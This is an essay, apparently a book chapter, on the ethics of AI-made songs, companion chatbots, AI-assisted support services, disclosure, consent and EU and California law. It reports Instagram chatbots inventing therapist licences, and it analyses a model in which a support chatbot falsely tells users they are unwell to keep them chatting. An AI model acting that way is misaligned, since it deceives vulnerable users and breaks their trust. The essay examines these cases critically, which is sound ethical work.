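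The signalling account may be right about why audiences care, but it gives them only a weak grievance. If the listener is ultimately interested in the folk band's members as possible mates or allies, she has lost some information about four people she was never going to meet. Thickness theory doesn't give her a complaint on its own either, because an AI song also has a history. That history involves engineers, somebody's prompt and the millions of people whose work went into the training data, so her complaint has to be that somebody told her a different one.

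### Grief that nobody felt

Scott Robbins and Inga Blundell (2025), in *Losing Our Voice?*, argue that generative AI can produce only "human-like expression". They think it is a category mistake to say that an AI communicates, because it has no emotions or point of view to communicate, and they don't expect more computing power to change this. They agree with Tolstoy that art aims to infect people with an emotion the artist has experienced. On this view, no artist passed on the grief that the woman in the car felt.

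Tolstoy's requirement that artists have felt the emotion they convey is too strict even for human art. A songwriter can write a lament for money, while cheerful, about a brother he never had, and few people would say that it expresses no grief. This is partly because sounds can be sad in the way a basset hound's face is sad, whatever the dog is feeling. An AI's song can be sad in the same way, so a listener who hears sadness in it isn't mishearing it.

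But the songwriter, unlike the dog, kept certain words because he judged them true to what he knew from losing people or watching others lose them. He might have judged badly, and a bereaved listener could tell him so. If Robbins and Blundell are right about AI, an AI's words may be just as apt, but it had no experience of loss to check them against.

Stellar's defence of Jacub raises the question of what the team contributed and what the AI did. Suppose one of the team wrote the words after a breakup and used AI only for the voice and the guitars. The song then expresses that person's feelings as well as any other song would, and people who heard a real breakup in it were right. If the AI also wrote the words, and the team picked the best version from a large batch, it is harder to say whose feelings the song expresses. Robbins and Blundell would ask whether the person was responding to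 what the AI produced or using it to express something of their own. They add that the audience usually can't know. They fear that people who keep encountering AI work presented as human will stop trying to understand what an artist meant, in case there is nothing to understand.

### The case for doing without an author

In "The Death of the Author" (1967), the French critic Roland Barthes argued that readers make a text's meaning, and that critics should stop looking for it in the author's life and intentions. The Last Analogue's personal essay *Authorship in the Age of AI* extends the idea to ChatGPT, arguing that if one of its sentences moves you, the connection happened in your mind, as such connections always do.

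The essay quotes a description of reading from Alan Bennett's play *The History Boys*. A reader comes across a thought they had believed was theirs alone, set down by a stranger who may be long dead, and feels as if a hand has come out and taken theirs. But this is better evidence for the other side, because the reader already had the thought and learned from the book that somebody else had had it too.

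In *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, Noti-Victor replies to Barthes by granting that the author's intention may have no special authority over what a text means. He thinks the dialogue between author and reader doesn't depend on that authority, provided that both are human. He quotes the journalist Jay Caspian Kang, who says that we read books and listen to songs "to see the self in another self", or just to find out what other people can create. A reader who knows nothing about an author and misunderstands the book has still been in contact with someone. Noti-Victor does not think it immoral to make art with AI, and objects only to hiding its use from people who might want this contact.

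If the only requirement is that a human made the work, anonymous works meet it. We don't know who painted the animals on cave walls, but we know that somebody did. Ben Camp, who teaches songwriting at Berklee College of Music, gives other examples in Berklee's *The Velvet Sundown*. Gorillaz appear as cartoon characters, Daft Punk performed in helmets, and fans enjoyed the mystery. Camp regards AI as the newest tool of the ghost artist, but Daft Punk's fans knew that there were two men inside the helmets.

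Nature is a harder case for Noti-Victor, because birdsong can move people to tears and has no author. In Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790), an innkeeper whose guests have come to enjoy the country air has no nightingale, so he hides a boy in the bushes to imitate one with a reed. The guests are charmed until they discover the trick, and then, Kant says, nobody can bear to listen for long. They wanted a bird and were disappointed to find a human performer, though the innkeeper had also tricked them. So people don't need a human author to be moved, but they may still care a great deal about what they are listening to.

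A last argument is that AI art does have a human author, the person who wrote the prompts and chose among the results. Licon thinks the prompter usually does too little to count as an author, but the way some of Camp's students work makes this less clear. They start with their own idea for a lyric, get verses from a language model, keep a few lines, and go back and forth until the song is finished. Camp asks whether the result is AI music or human music. The novelist Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's most prestigious literary awards, with a book that took about 5% of its text word for word from ChatGPT, and she is still its author by any sensible standard. Anscomb's *Creating Art with AI* mentions people who err in the other direction by exhibiting pictures and giving the AI sole credit.

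A contributor to The Sound Cafe was deeply moved by a song about their own life, a gift from their wife, Anne, and learned only afterwards that an AI had made it. Anne wanted to give something lasting and personal, and she succeeded. She may not have written any of it, but the contributor could reasonably feel that it came from her. A stranger who prompts for a sad song and uploads the result has nobody in mind. The late nights at Stellar might put its team somewhere between Anne and the stranger, and if so, the team could have mentioned that work in Jacub's biography.

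### What presenters owe an audience

The relational account offers little guidance on an audience of strangers, such as Dalton's followers, who have no personal tie to Dallas Little. Fans become attached to particular artists, and Noti-Victor counts fandom among the reasons people care how a work was made, but even a devoted fan can't demand that a singer write her next record herself. Anne's present is different because she and her spouse have a relationship, and they can work out between them whether she should have written it herself.

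The deception account applies better, though whether it implies a wrong depends on what the presenter claimed. A person who uploads AI instrumentals under a project name makes no explicit claim about who made them, even if most listeners assume a human did. Little gave Dalton a lined face and songs about getting old. He could say that Dalton is a character, as Ziggy Stardust was, but Ziggy's audience knew that David Bowie was playing him. A record label's biography calls Sienna Rose "a storyteller of the heart", and if she doesn't exist, that is a false claim about why anyone should listen to her. If the folk band's biography said that the singer had buried his brother, that would be a lie about what the woman was crying over.

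It isn't always clear who made a claim. Mouriquand (2025), in *The Velvet Sundown explained*, quoted indignant posts on X insisting that every lyric and every mistake was "HUMAN". Berklee's timeline shows that these came from a hoaxer using the name Andrew Frelon, who pretended to speak for the band from a fake account. Whoever ran the real project is responsible for the four invented members but not for Frelon's posts.

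It also matters what people gave in return. A stream costs a subscriber nothing extra, but iTunes sells downloads, so people had paid for "Another Day Old". Buyers who thought they were supporting an elderly soul singer have a complaint like Cardinal Riario's about the cupid he bought as an antique, though for a much smaller sum. Competition judges can have a similar complaint. In 2023 Boris Eldagsen won a prize at the Sony World Photography Awards with an AI-generated image, then revealed its origin and turned down the award. If he had kept it, the other photographers would have had a grievance too.

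American copyright law gives sellers a reason not to disclose that AI made a work. According to The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Hidden AI in Commercial Artwork* (2026), the law does not protect work created by a nonhuman, so a company that admits an AI made a song may be unable to stop others from using it. Noti-Victor suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could act when an omission about a work's origin "materially misleads consumers". That standard would cover omissions that affect what people choose, but most omissions would fall outside it.

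Many people say they care whether music is made by AI. A study for Deezer found that 52% of respondents were uncomfortable about being unable to tell AI music from human music, DW reported. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey by the data company Luminate, in which net interest in AI music fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025. About a third of the people surveyed were indifferent. In a study reported by Scientific American, people who heard pairs of songs correctly identified the AI-generated one 53% of the time, which is close to chance. So a seller who invents a singer knows that some of the audience would object and that they can't reliably tell by ear.

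The third who are indifferent to AI origin have little to complain about. One commenter on the original version of "I Run" wrote, "AI or not, this is a serious tune". Telling this person a false story about the singer would still have been a lie, but everything they wanted was in the recording.

The man on the porch had more to lose. He seems to have heard Dalton as an old man who shared his understanding of getting old. If the song made him feel less alone because of Dalton, the feeling didn't fit, since Dalton didn't exist. Some of the comfort might still survive the discovery. Plenty of people his age feel what the song describes, and a few of them were probably among the friends he sent it to. If they wrote back to say they loved it, he did have the company of real people.

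Suppose the woman alone in the car has lost a brother too, and takes from the song that someone else got through it and could sing about it afterwards. She is then relying on the song as a kind of testimony, which is false. The band's inventor may not have expected anyone to rely on it so much. But a person who makes up a past for an invented singer so that sad songs will move people more is asking listeners to believe in that singer's grief, and wrongs the ones who do.

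## AI companions and support services, with the machine known or hidden

The woman in the car can't write to the folk singer and get an answer. The chat user, who thought the woman he loved was human, could write to her at any hour and always got a reply. But many people knowingly talk to AI companions, chatbots designed for continuing friendly or romantic conversation.

This section uses two more invented people, the widow and the role-player. The widow chats every night with an app that she knows is an AI, and it tells her that it missed her. The role-player is a man writing a space adventure with a chatbot that plays the ship's doctor. In the third chapter, the doctor falls in love with the man's character, the captain.

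Only the chat user isn't told that the words come from an AI. The role-player isn't wrong about anything as long as he treats the doctor as fictional. The widow's case is harder to classify because she knows that a machine produced the words but may be wrong about whether anything missed her.

### What Koko told its users

Koko, a nonprofit whose users ask one another for help and answer one another's posts, ran a test that came close to the help-seeker's case. For a few days in October 2022, it let the people writing answers use drafts from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. Koko's co-founder Rob Morris described the test the following January in a Twitter thread, *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*. GPT-3 had helped with about 30,000 messages. Recipients rated these significantly higher than messages that people had written alone, and response times halved to well under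 a minute. Koko withdrew the feature anyway. Morris wrote that it "didn't work" once people learned that a machine had helped write the messages.

Many readers concluded that Koko had comforted thousands of distressed people with AI messages and told them only afterwards. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan called using AI without informing users "grossly unethical", according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Furor over use of ChatGPT in mental healthcare* (2023). Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* reported that users seemed to have had no warning.

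Morris then gave a different account. In Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023), he said that each of these messages carried the words "written in collaboration with kokobot", that recipients could decide whether to read it, and that Koko had introduced them to the idea when they joined. New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) carries a note that its editors updated it to reflect his clarifications.

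Morris explained in Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* that the people for whom it "didn't work" were he and his own team. They had learned to recognise GPT-3's well-written but formulaic replies, and stopped the test because it "felt kind of sterile". If he is right, the Koko test is poor evidence that people feel cheated when they learn that an AI wrote a kind message.

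The label was still vague. When Vice tried the service, a chatbot guided the whole process, asking helpers to choose an opening such as "I've been there" or "Sorry to hear this :(" and then add a few sentences of their own. If the service worked the same way in October, a recipient could easily have thought that "in collaboration with kokobot" meant the helper had chosen an opening from that menu. The label also didn't distinguish a draft the helper had rewritten from one sent unchanged. And someone in distress with one reply waiting has little choice about whether to read it.

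### Judging Koko

A hedonist would mostly approve of the test, because waiting is hard on a frightened person and the replies came sooner and got better ratings. The ratings are believable, since Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* describes a separate study in which recipients rated messages that peer supporters had written with an AI's help as 20 percent more empathetic. The hedonist would mainly worry that recipients would learn to spot the formula, as Morris did, and find later messages empty. Better writing might help with that, but a clearer label would not.

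On the deception account, how recipients understood the label matters, and so does Koko's promise on the chat platform Discord to connect users with "real people who truly get you". A real person sent every message, so the promise was partly true even of the AI drafts. But a helper who sent a draft unread had not understood the user. A draft that said "I've been there" is a clearer problem, because the helper might not have been. A helper who picked the same words from the menu at least had the chance to consider whether they were true.

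Morris's explanation is close to the relational account. He wrote that machines don't take time out of their day to think about you, and compared an AI's reply to an e-card, which we may appreciate less than a card that somebody bought and posted. But a stranger on Koko owes you much less than a friend does. Koko's promise was the main basis for what users could expect, and a helper who read the post, checked that the draft suited it and sent the draft had partly kept that promise, whereas nobody read the help-seeker's message.

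People who use Koko seem to care whether AI is involved. Agarwal (2024), in *More people are turning to mental health AI chatbots*, reports that most users given the option of AI involvement opted out. So if Morris's account is accurate, Koko's fault was labelling something important too vaguely, which is less serious than hiding it. Critics also objected that Koko had run a test on vulnerable people without an ethics board, and even a perfect label would not have answered that objection.

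### Sparrow's robot dogs

The widow has a clear label, since the app is openly an AI. The philosopher Robert Sparrow would still object to it. Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, discussed AIBO, a plastic robot dog that Sony advertised as a "true companion with real emotions and instincts". Some researchers hoped that such robots would comfort lonely old people, and Sparrow argued that this would be wrong even if it worked:

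1. The most important benefits of having a pet come from a relationship with a creature that has experiences of its own.
2. A robot pet has no experiences.
3. So its owner can get those benefits only by believing, perhaps unconsciously, that the robot loves her back.
4. We have a duty to ourselves, though a weak one, to see the world accurately.
5. So people who design robots to encourage this false belief act wrongly.

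Sparrow does not think the owner of a robot pet does anything very bad. She fails in a duty to herself, and he says it might be over-dramatic to call that unethical. He blames the people who make the robot or give it to her. In his view, giving an elderly aunt a robot dog to amuse her is like giving her a television or a spinning top. But if she begins to treat it as a real pet, you have done her a disservice, and if you intended or foresaw this, you have wronged her.

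Sparrow also thinks the comfort is worth nothing. He imagines a virtual reality machine that convinces our grandparents they are going to balls and skiing downhill while they lie in a drab nursing home. He expects few readers to accept this, even if the grandparents were willing. But the split answers in Weijers's experience-machine study suggest that people disagree about this more than he assumes. A widow who sleeps better after talking to her app has also gained something, even if it isn't companionship.

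Step 3 is the weakest. Sparrow argues that if someone knows her robot is inanimate and still loves it as she would love a real pet, she must unconsciously hold a mistaken belief. But readers cry over Anna Karenina without believing that she was real. In *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, Raffaele Rodogno denies that these attachments involve the sentimentality that Sparrow deplores.

The comparison with fiction suits the role-player better than the widow. Tolstoy's readers don't expect Anna Karenina to be grateful for their sympathy, but the app addresses the widow by name and asks about her hip, and if it says it missed her, it is referring to her own absence. She may play along on some nights and half believe it on others. Justice Everywhere's *Is there anything wrong with allowing oneself to feel liked* treats this as a question about self-deception, which seems right for the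 nights when she half believes it.

### Coeckelbergh's reply

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, thinks deception is the wrong objection to emotional robots. His paper *Are emotional robots deceptive?* distinguishes three accusations: that the robot intends to deceive us, that its emotions are unreal, and that it pretends to be a kind of thing it isn't.

He replies to the first that robots have no intentions, and that their designers usually just want people to communicate with them easily. Even an intention to create an illusion can be innocent, as when film-makers show children talking bears and rabbits. He answers the second by pointing out that many of us respond emotionally to characters in films and games without minding that they are artificial. If "real" emotions are those that express an inner self, critics are relying on a fairly modern and Romantic idea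 of people.

His answer to the third accusation is the most radical. He doubts that we can separate what a robot really is from how it appears to us. It appears as a machine in a laboratory and may appear as a companion at home, and he sees no reason why the laboratory view should always take priority. A philosopher who tells happy owners that their experience is an illusion may also be paternalistic, the same fault critics find in people who give robots to the elderly for their own good.

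This is persuasive about the role-player, and partly about the widow. Telling her every evening that the app was only a machine would be tiresome, because she already knows. But the reply depends on her being able to see the app both ways. The chat user couldn't, because the dating app's owners had hidden the machine from him. Whatever we think about appearance and reality, they knew that no such woman existed, and he didn't.

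Coeckelbergh's comparison with talking animals also overlooks that an AI companion, unlike a bear in a film, can prompt a child to stay up later and renew a subscription. He accepts some limits of this kind. He agrees with Sparrow that using robots to reduce old people's human contact is a moral problem, and he advises designers who want people's trust to avoid robots that seem deceptive.

In *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena* (2017), Coeckelbergh compares designers to stage magicians, a comparison he takes from the software designer Bruce Tognazzini. Tognazzini distinguished the magician's reality of sleights of hand and trick devices from the spectators' reality, in which the laws of nature seem to fail. He thought magicians must be honest about what they do. Coeckelbergh adds that users help create the performance and so share responsibility for it. The role-player shares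 that responsibility when he writes half the scenes. The chat user also put a great deal into his romance, but he can't share responsibility because he didn't know he was in a performance.

The same paper mentions an example from Noel and Amanda Sharkey, who write about the ethics of robots. A puppeteer creates the illusion that puppets are interacting with each other and with the audience, and there is nothing wrong with that. The Sharkeys object when someone uses such an illusion to lure a child into a false relationship with a robot. The presenter's purpose in using an illusion seems a better test than whether there is one.

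### What can stay hidden when the machine is known

People who are told they are talking to an AI can still be misled about its qualifications, feelings and purpose. 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* reported that user-made bots on Instagram invented licence numbers, practices and education when asked for their credentials. A user who knows that a therapist is an AI might still trust it more if she thinks it is licensed. In a poll reported by KFF Health News, about 3 in 10 respondents aged 18 to 29 had turned to AI chatbots for mental or emotional health advice in the past year, and nearly 60% of adults who had used a chatbot for mental health did not follow up with a human professional.

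*A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 studies of the ethics of human-like chatbots. Features such as a name, an avatar or the phrase "I feel" can invite people to see a chatbot as a social partner. The review cites a 2025 meta-analysis that found such features have a small positive effect on how people respond, for instance on trust and rapport. Some of the 22 studies argue that these features can support users' well-being, though most concentrate on the risks. The review also notes that companies may gain from keeping users engaged, while the users bear much of the harm.

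A chatbot can also be wrong about the user herself, or its developer can be dishonest about her. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) models a support chatbot whose developer wants people to keep chatting. Each evening the user either needs support or doesn't, and she isn't sure which. The chatbot can tell, and says either "you are in a bad state" or "you are in a good state". The probability that she needs support is *p*, and she will chat only if she believes that probability is at least *x*. If *p* is less than *x*, she won't chat unless something changes her mind.

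The most profitable policy is to tell her the truth whenever she needs support, and to say that she is in a bad state on some of her good evenings too. The model gives the share of good evenings on which the developer can get away with this:

*p*(1 − *x*) ÷ *x*(1 − *p*)

Suppose that *p* is 0.3 and *x* is 0.5. Out of 100 evenings, she needs support on 30 and is fine on 70. The chatbot tells her she is in a bad state on all 30 bad evenings and on three-sevenths (0.15 ÷ 0.35) of the good ones, which is another 30. When she hears this, there is a 50% chance that it is true, which is just enough to make her chat.

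In the model, she gains 1 − *x* for chatting when she needs to and *x* for not using the app when she doesn't need to. Both gains are 0.5 here.

| The chatbot's reports | Evenings she chats, out of 100 | Her total gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35 |
| Always true | 30 | 50 |
| False on 30 of her good evenings | 60 | 35 |

Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the chatbot gains from the deception without harming the user, because she does no worse than if she had never chatted. But that holds only in comparison with a chatbot that tells her nothing. They assume that she would not chat with a truthful chatbot either, yet on their own assumptions she would chat on the 30 evenings when it told her she needed to, and would gain 50. The false reports therefore leave her 15 worse off than truthful ones would. Under the counterfactual definition of harm, whether the developer harmed her again depends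 on whether we compare the lies with silence or with honesty.

In the model, a user has some protection if she has her own idea of how she feels, because the developer must then use fewer false reports or she will stop believing them. If her private sense of her state is right 75% of the time, the number of false reports on good evenings falls from 30 to 10. The model involves no real users, and a lonely widow may not weigh probabilities carefully. But it shows that a service can be completely open about using AI and still deceive people about something that matters more to them.

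Collins (2026), in *Stuck in the Turing Matrix*, treats deception and inauthenticity as separate questions, which helps describe the widow's position. If you discover that a band you follow on Spotify is machine-made, somebody has deceived you. If you open your podcast with computer-generated music, the music may be inauthentic, but you aren't trying to fool anyone. An app that says "I missed you" under a clear AI label may be as harmless as the podcast music. The message becomes deceptive if the company expects her to believe it and profits when she does.

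### Who is to blame when nobody wrote the words

A language model, not an employee of the company, produced the message "I missed you", perhaps because people write such things in the texts it learned from. If the model has no intentions, it can't have wronged the widow, and it may seem that nobody did.

Sparrow argues that designers are responsible for what they can foresee. He thinks it may be wrong to sell a robot if people will predictably form attachments based on false beliefs, even if the designers didn't want that. A company whose app tells thousands of customers that it missed them can foresee that some will believe it, and keeping the phrase is then the company's decision. In the model by Pahuja and colleagues, the developer likewise chooses how often the reports are false.

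At Koko, helpers decided whether to send GPT-3's drafts. The linguist Emily Bender asked in Vice whether the company was pushing all the accountability onto community members who chose to use the AI. Koko and the helpers both seem to bear some responsibility, because Koko offered the drafts and wrote the label, and the helpers knew whether they had read the post they were answering.

The role-player may be responsible for his own situation. If he told the chatbot to make the doctor fall in love, he can't complain that it did. If he later forgets that he wrote the romance and starts to believe in it, he has mostly fooled himself. But a company that noticed this and used it to sell him more chapters would be taking advantage of him.

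### If the machine had feelings

All this assumes that the AI feels nothing. Some people think AI systems might have feelings, now or later, and others think they can't. The philosopher Eva Weber-Guskar calls these systems "emotionalized" rather than emotional, to distinguish their capacities from ours. But what would change if a companion did feel affection?

Perhaps nearly everything would change for the widow if the app had feelings. Sparrow says that his arguments "lapse" if somebody succeeds in giving a robot a real personality, and that there would presumably be nothing wrong with loving it. If the app had missed her, her affection would be fitting and they would have a relationship. But the feelings would have to match the words, and an AI might have feelings of some kind and still produce "I missed you" only because the company had trained it to greet every returning customer that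 way.

The chat user would still have been wronged if one of the people the studio hired for video calls had grown fond of him. That person's feelings would have been real, but the woman in the profile, with her job and her home town, would have been invented. The same would be true if an AI had grown fond of him. He might be glad to learn that somebody had cared, and might even want to keep talking, but the owners would have lied to him about who he was talking to.

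The help-seeker's case lies between these two. If the AI that read her message could care about her, something heard her, and part of what she believed was true. But she may have wanted a human, or someone who had once had a panic attack, and the service let her think she had found one.

Coeckelbergh would probably give less weight to the question than Sparrow does. The chapter *Social Robots and Society* describes a similar split over whether robots deserve moral consideration. Some philosophers think it depends on what properties robots have, imitate or represent, while others think it depends on how people relate to them. If the relationship is what counts, the widow's evenings with the app may be good whether or not the app feels anything. Danaher's ethical behaviourism leads to a similar verdict, but on the basis of how the app behaves.

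A company that trains a companion app to tell a widow that the app missed her is making a claim without good evidence. We can judge the company for this without deciding whether AI systems feel. If the claim turned out to be true, she would have no false belief and nobody would have deceived her, but the company would still have been reckless with her trust, like a dealer who sells a picture as a Vermeer without checking and happens to be right.

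## Disclosure and consent: when not telling is permissible

The widow knows that a machine writes to her, so nobody has hidden that from her. A support service could also be open with students without labelling every reply, by explaining at sign-up that some replies come from AI and asking whether they want to know which ones. If a student says no, it would be odd for her to complain later that nobody told her. But her agreement rules out only complaints about what she agreed to.

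### The magician and the novelist

People who buy tickets to a magic show agree to let the magician fool them about how the tricks work. If he pretends to smash a borrowed watch and then gives it back, the owner has no grounds for complaint. But the audience hasn't agreed to let him keep the watch, or to let him tell a widower in the front row that he really can speak to the dead and offer the man a private session.

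Readers of novels agree to invented characters, but not to an invented note about the author on the back cover. Likewise, someone listening to a song agrees to a fictional brother in the lyrics, but not to an invented biography of the singer.

### Asking not to know

Suppose AI writes 40 of every 100 replies, and the service says so when it asks students whether they want to be told which ones. A student who ticks "no" and remembers the figure correctly believes that any given reply has a 40% chance of coming from a machine, so she has no false belief about its origin. She has also chosen to confide in whoever or whatever reads her message.

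She might want this arrangement because a label would spoil some of the comfort. But leaving replies unlabelled can also reduce the comfort, since Rubin and colleagues found that people feel less empathy in a reply when they suspect AI wrote it. Suppose a reply is worth 4 to her if she is sure a volunteer wrote it and 3 if it has an AI label. If volunteers write 60 of 100 replies and AI writes the rest, the labelled replies are worth 60 × 4 + 40 × 3, or 360. If doubt reduces every unlabelled reply to 3.5, the total is 350, and she would be better off with labels.

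Her agreement can also go out of date. If the share of AI replies rises from 40% to 95%, the service should ask her again. She may also have agreed when she was calm and want to know later, on a bad night. She must therefore be able to change her mind, and the service must answer truthfully if she asks.

She may also forget and, by March, think that everyone who writes to her is a volunteer. That belief would be false, but it wouldn't automatically cancel her agreement. If you tell your friends you would love a surprise party, they may lie to you about dinner long after you have forgotten saying so, because you wanted to forget and be fooled. The student's case is similar only if she wanted to forget, and ticking a box is poor evidence that she did.

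The dating app could not have used this method. If an app told people that three-quarters of its profiles were fake and asked whether they wanted to know which, very few would tick "no". Its owners therefore can't claim that the chat user would have agreed not to be told.

### A notice that covers everything

Many websites would rather put a line at the bottom of the page, such as "Some content here is AI-made". This is much weaker than the tick-box, because nobody has asked the reader anything. At best, it changes what a careful reader expects.

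A notice that AI writes "some" replies may still mislead. Suppose AI writes 95 of every 100 replies, and a student takes "some" to mean about one in ten. She will be 90% confident that a volunteer wrote hers, when she should be 5% confident. The notice is true, but a manager who chose "some" to reassure her has deceived her.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) reject as insufficient both general chatbot notices, such as "Services on this website use AI", and disclosures that appear only in the terms and conditions. The Commission adds that people may know chatbots exist without recognising one when they meet it.

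A general notice can be enough where nobody relies on any one item having a human author, as with a library of background music for dentists' waiting rooms. But it doesn't correct a specific lie. If a streaming service announces that some of its artists are AI, a listener can still be deceived by an AI band's biography that names four invented musicians.

### Telling people afterwards

Researchers repair a deception fairly well when they debrief participants, as Festor and colleagues did, because participants gave up little during the study and can often withdraw their data.

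If the mourner's friend tells him about the AI's role in the eulogy six months after the funeral, she stops sustaining his false belief. If he gave her his mother's ring, he can decide whether she should keep it. She can also offer to write down some of her own memories of his mother, which may mean more to him than the eulogy did. But it is too late for him to choose how to hear the eulogy, and telling him may spoil one of his few good memories of that week.

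A hedonist would probably advise her to keep quiet, because telling him makes the loss certain, while he is very unlikely to find out by himself. On the deception account, she still has a reason to tell him. Her motive also matters, because if she mainly wants to stop feeling guilty, telling him may be a way of asking him to comfort her.

Late disclosure repairs the most when the recipient can get something back. The support service could delete the help-seeker's messages and offer her a conversation with a volunteer, but the chat user can't recover the months he spent.

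### The case for a duty to label

The philosopher Sarah Fisher argues in *Something AI Should Tell You* (2024) that social media platforms should make people label AI-generated content, partly because readers need to know when to check for errors. AI can portray things that never happened as convincingly as a recording, and language models make different mistakes from people. This matters to the help-seeker if she asks for a clinic's phone number, since a model may invent one, but much less to someone who is moved by a song.

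The rest of Fisher's argument concerns expression. She thinks we would appreciate *Guernica* or Austen's *Emma* differently, and probably less, if we learned that AI had produced them. A label would let us admire the prompt or the engineers' skill without crediting the AI with depth of feeling. Fisher admits that this argument is fairly weak, because appreciating art in the wrong way harms people less than many kinds of speech do.

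We can make assertions because listeners expect most speakers to be sincere. Fisher also worries that unlabelled AI text, which she compares to "fleets of undercover bullshitters" joining the conversation, might lead people to stop expecting sincerity from anyone. She calls this risk speculative. If she is right, condolences are at risk too, since "I'm so sorry for your loss" comforts people only if they think somebody is sorry.

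But damage to a shared practice harms everyone who uses it. That gives presenters a duty to the public without showing that a missing label wrongs this particular listener. Fisher's point about appreciation comes closer to showing that, though it is the one she thinks is weak.

Fisher's argument also leaves out the mourner. She thinks that when someone pastes ChatGPT's text into a post and adopts it, the text becomes their own expression and there is no case for a label. This is reasonable if we want to know whose opinion we are reading. The friend endorsed every sentence of the eulogy. But the mourner also cared who had found the words, and adopting them afterwards doesn't change who found them.

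Incomplete labelling can also mislead listeners. Suppose a service has 1,000 songs, of which AI made 300, and it labels 210 of those. The other 90 are among 790 unlabelled songs, so about one unlabelled song in nine is AI-made, compared with three in ten of all songs before labelling. Listeners who rely on the labels will be right more often. But if they assume that a song without a label must be human-made, they will be more convinced than before that those 90 are. Fisher accepts that people may trust labels more than they should.

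### The case against a general duty

A service can word its label so that it still offers some comfort. "An AI wrote this because nobody is on shift. Maria will read your message at eight" gives a frightened student something to look forward to. One objection to labels is that they take away comfort from people who need it, so if no volunteer is awake, the student may be better off not knowing who answered her. But that reasoning would equally justify lying to her if she asked outright.

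Another objection is that people can't easily say how much AI helped. Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025) make this case about research papers in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*. They had previously argued that disclosure should be mandatory. Word processors now include AI tools, and writers can't keep track of every sentence these tools touched. They will therefore write something like "ChatGPT was used to assist writing this manuscript", which doesn't help a reader judge any particular paragraph. Hosseini and colleagues compare ordinary writing tools to the post office, which is essential to a project that collects samples but isn't credited in its papers.

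They also worry about people writing in a second language. Reviewers may take an AI disclosure as a sign that English isn't the author's first language and judge the paper more harshly, although AI could have put such authors on a more equal footing. Hosseini and colleagues propose an optional checkbox that becomes visible only after the paper is published.

These are good arguments about editing, and they would justify a man in not telling his wife that an AI corrected the grammar in his letter to her. They don't justify hiding that an AI wrote the whole letter, because Hosseini and colleagues distinguish improving a text from generating one. The delayed checkbox doesn't suit love letters either, because it relies on a journal hiding the disclosure from its reviewers and showing it to later readers, and a love letter has only one reader.

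Hosseini and colleagues add that there is little point in an unenforceable rule, and editors can't reliably detect AI text. That is a reason for journals not to adopt such a rule, but it doesn't show that writers owe their readers nothing. People owe each other sincerity in an apology even though nobody can check for it.

In *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, Noti-Victor mentions an industry-run certification scheme as an alternative. If human-made works had a mark, listeners who care could look for it, and people who used AI for help wouldn't have to explain why. But listeners might assume that musicians who couldn't afford the certificate had used AI to generate their music.

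### What the law requires

The European Union's main disclosure rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, which the European Commission publishes as *Article 50*. A "provider" is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system professionally. The dates below come from the Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

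| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Inform people that they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text, sound, images and video | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Disclose that a deepfake is AI-made | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

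These rules mostly do not cover personal messages. People using AI for purely personal purposes have no duty to disclose it, and private letters are not published text. The provider still has to mark the output, but the mark is meant to be read by machines, so the mourner would not notice it.

Article 50 requires visible labels on only some AI-generated art. A publisher can sell an AI-generated fantasy novel without one, but deepfakes in music and film must be labelled in a way "that does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". Under the European Commission's guidelines, a deepfake can depict a realistic person who could plausibly exist, or reproduce that person's voice. An invented folk singer would therefore probably count, though the guidelines are not binding and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority. An instrumental with no invented performer is harder to classify.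 Deepfakes made before 2 August 2026 need no label, so Eddie Dalton's hit from that spring is exempt.

The rules on chatbots are stricter. Providers must make a chatbot disclose that it is an AI when somebody asks. The Commission also expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, including AI companions and conversations with people in distress. A service that mixes AI and human replies must identify the AI ones, unless people have properly reviewed and sent them. Article 50 has no exception for users who would rather not know, so the tick-box arrangement appears to be unlawful in the EU even for a student who wants it.

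California's 2018 bot law forbids using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to give a clear notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. According to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), the law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but excludes bots used only for customer service and game characters that can discuss only the game. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, according to the law firm Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*.

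Neither California law covers a eulogy or an ordinary song. The state's AI Transparency Act does require disclosures in AI-generated content, and Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025) reports that legislators moved the Act's deadline to 2 August 2026.

### Who should tell, and what would be enough

The person who presents the work usually knows its origin and can disclose it most easily. Developers can embed marks in AI content, and platforms can display them. Article 50 of the EU AI Act places no labelling duty on platforms that only host other people's AI content, though the Commission encourages them to preserve labels.

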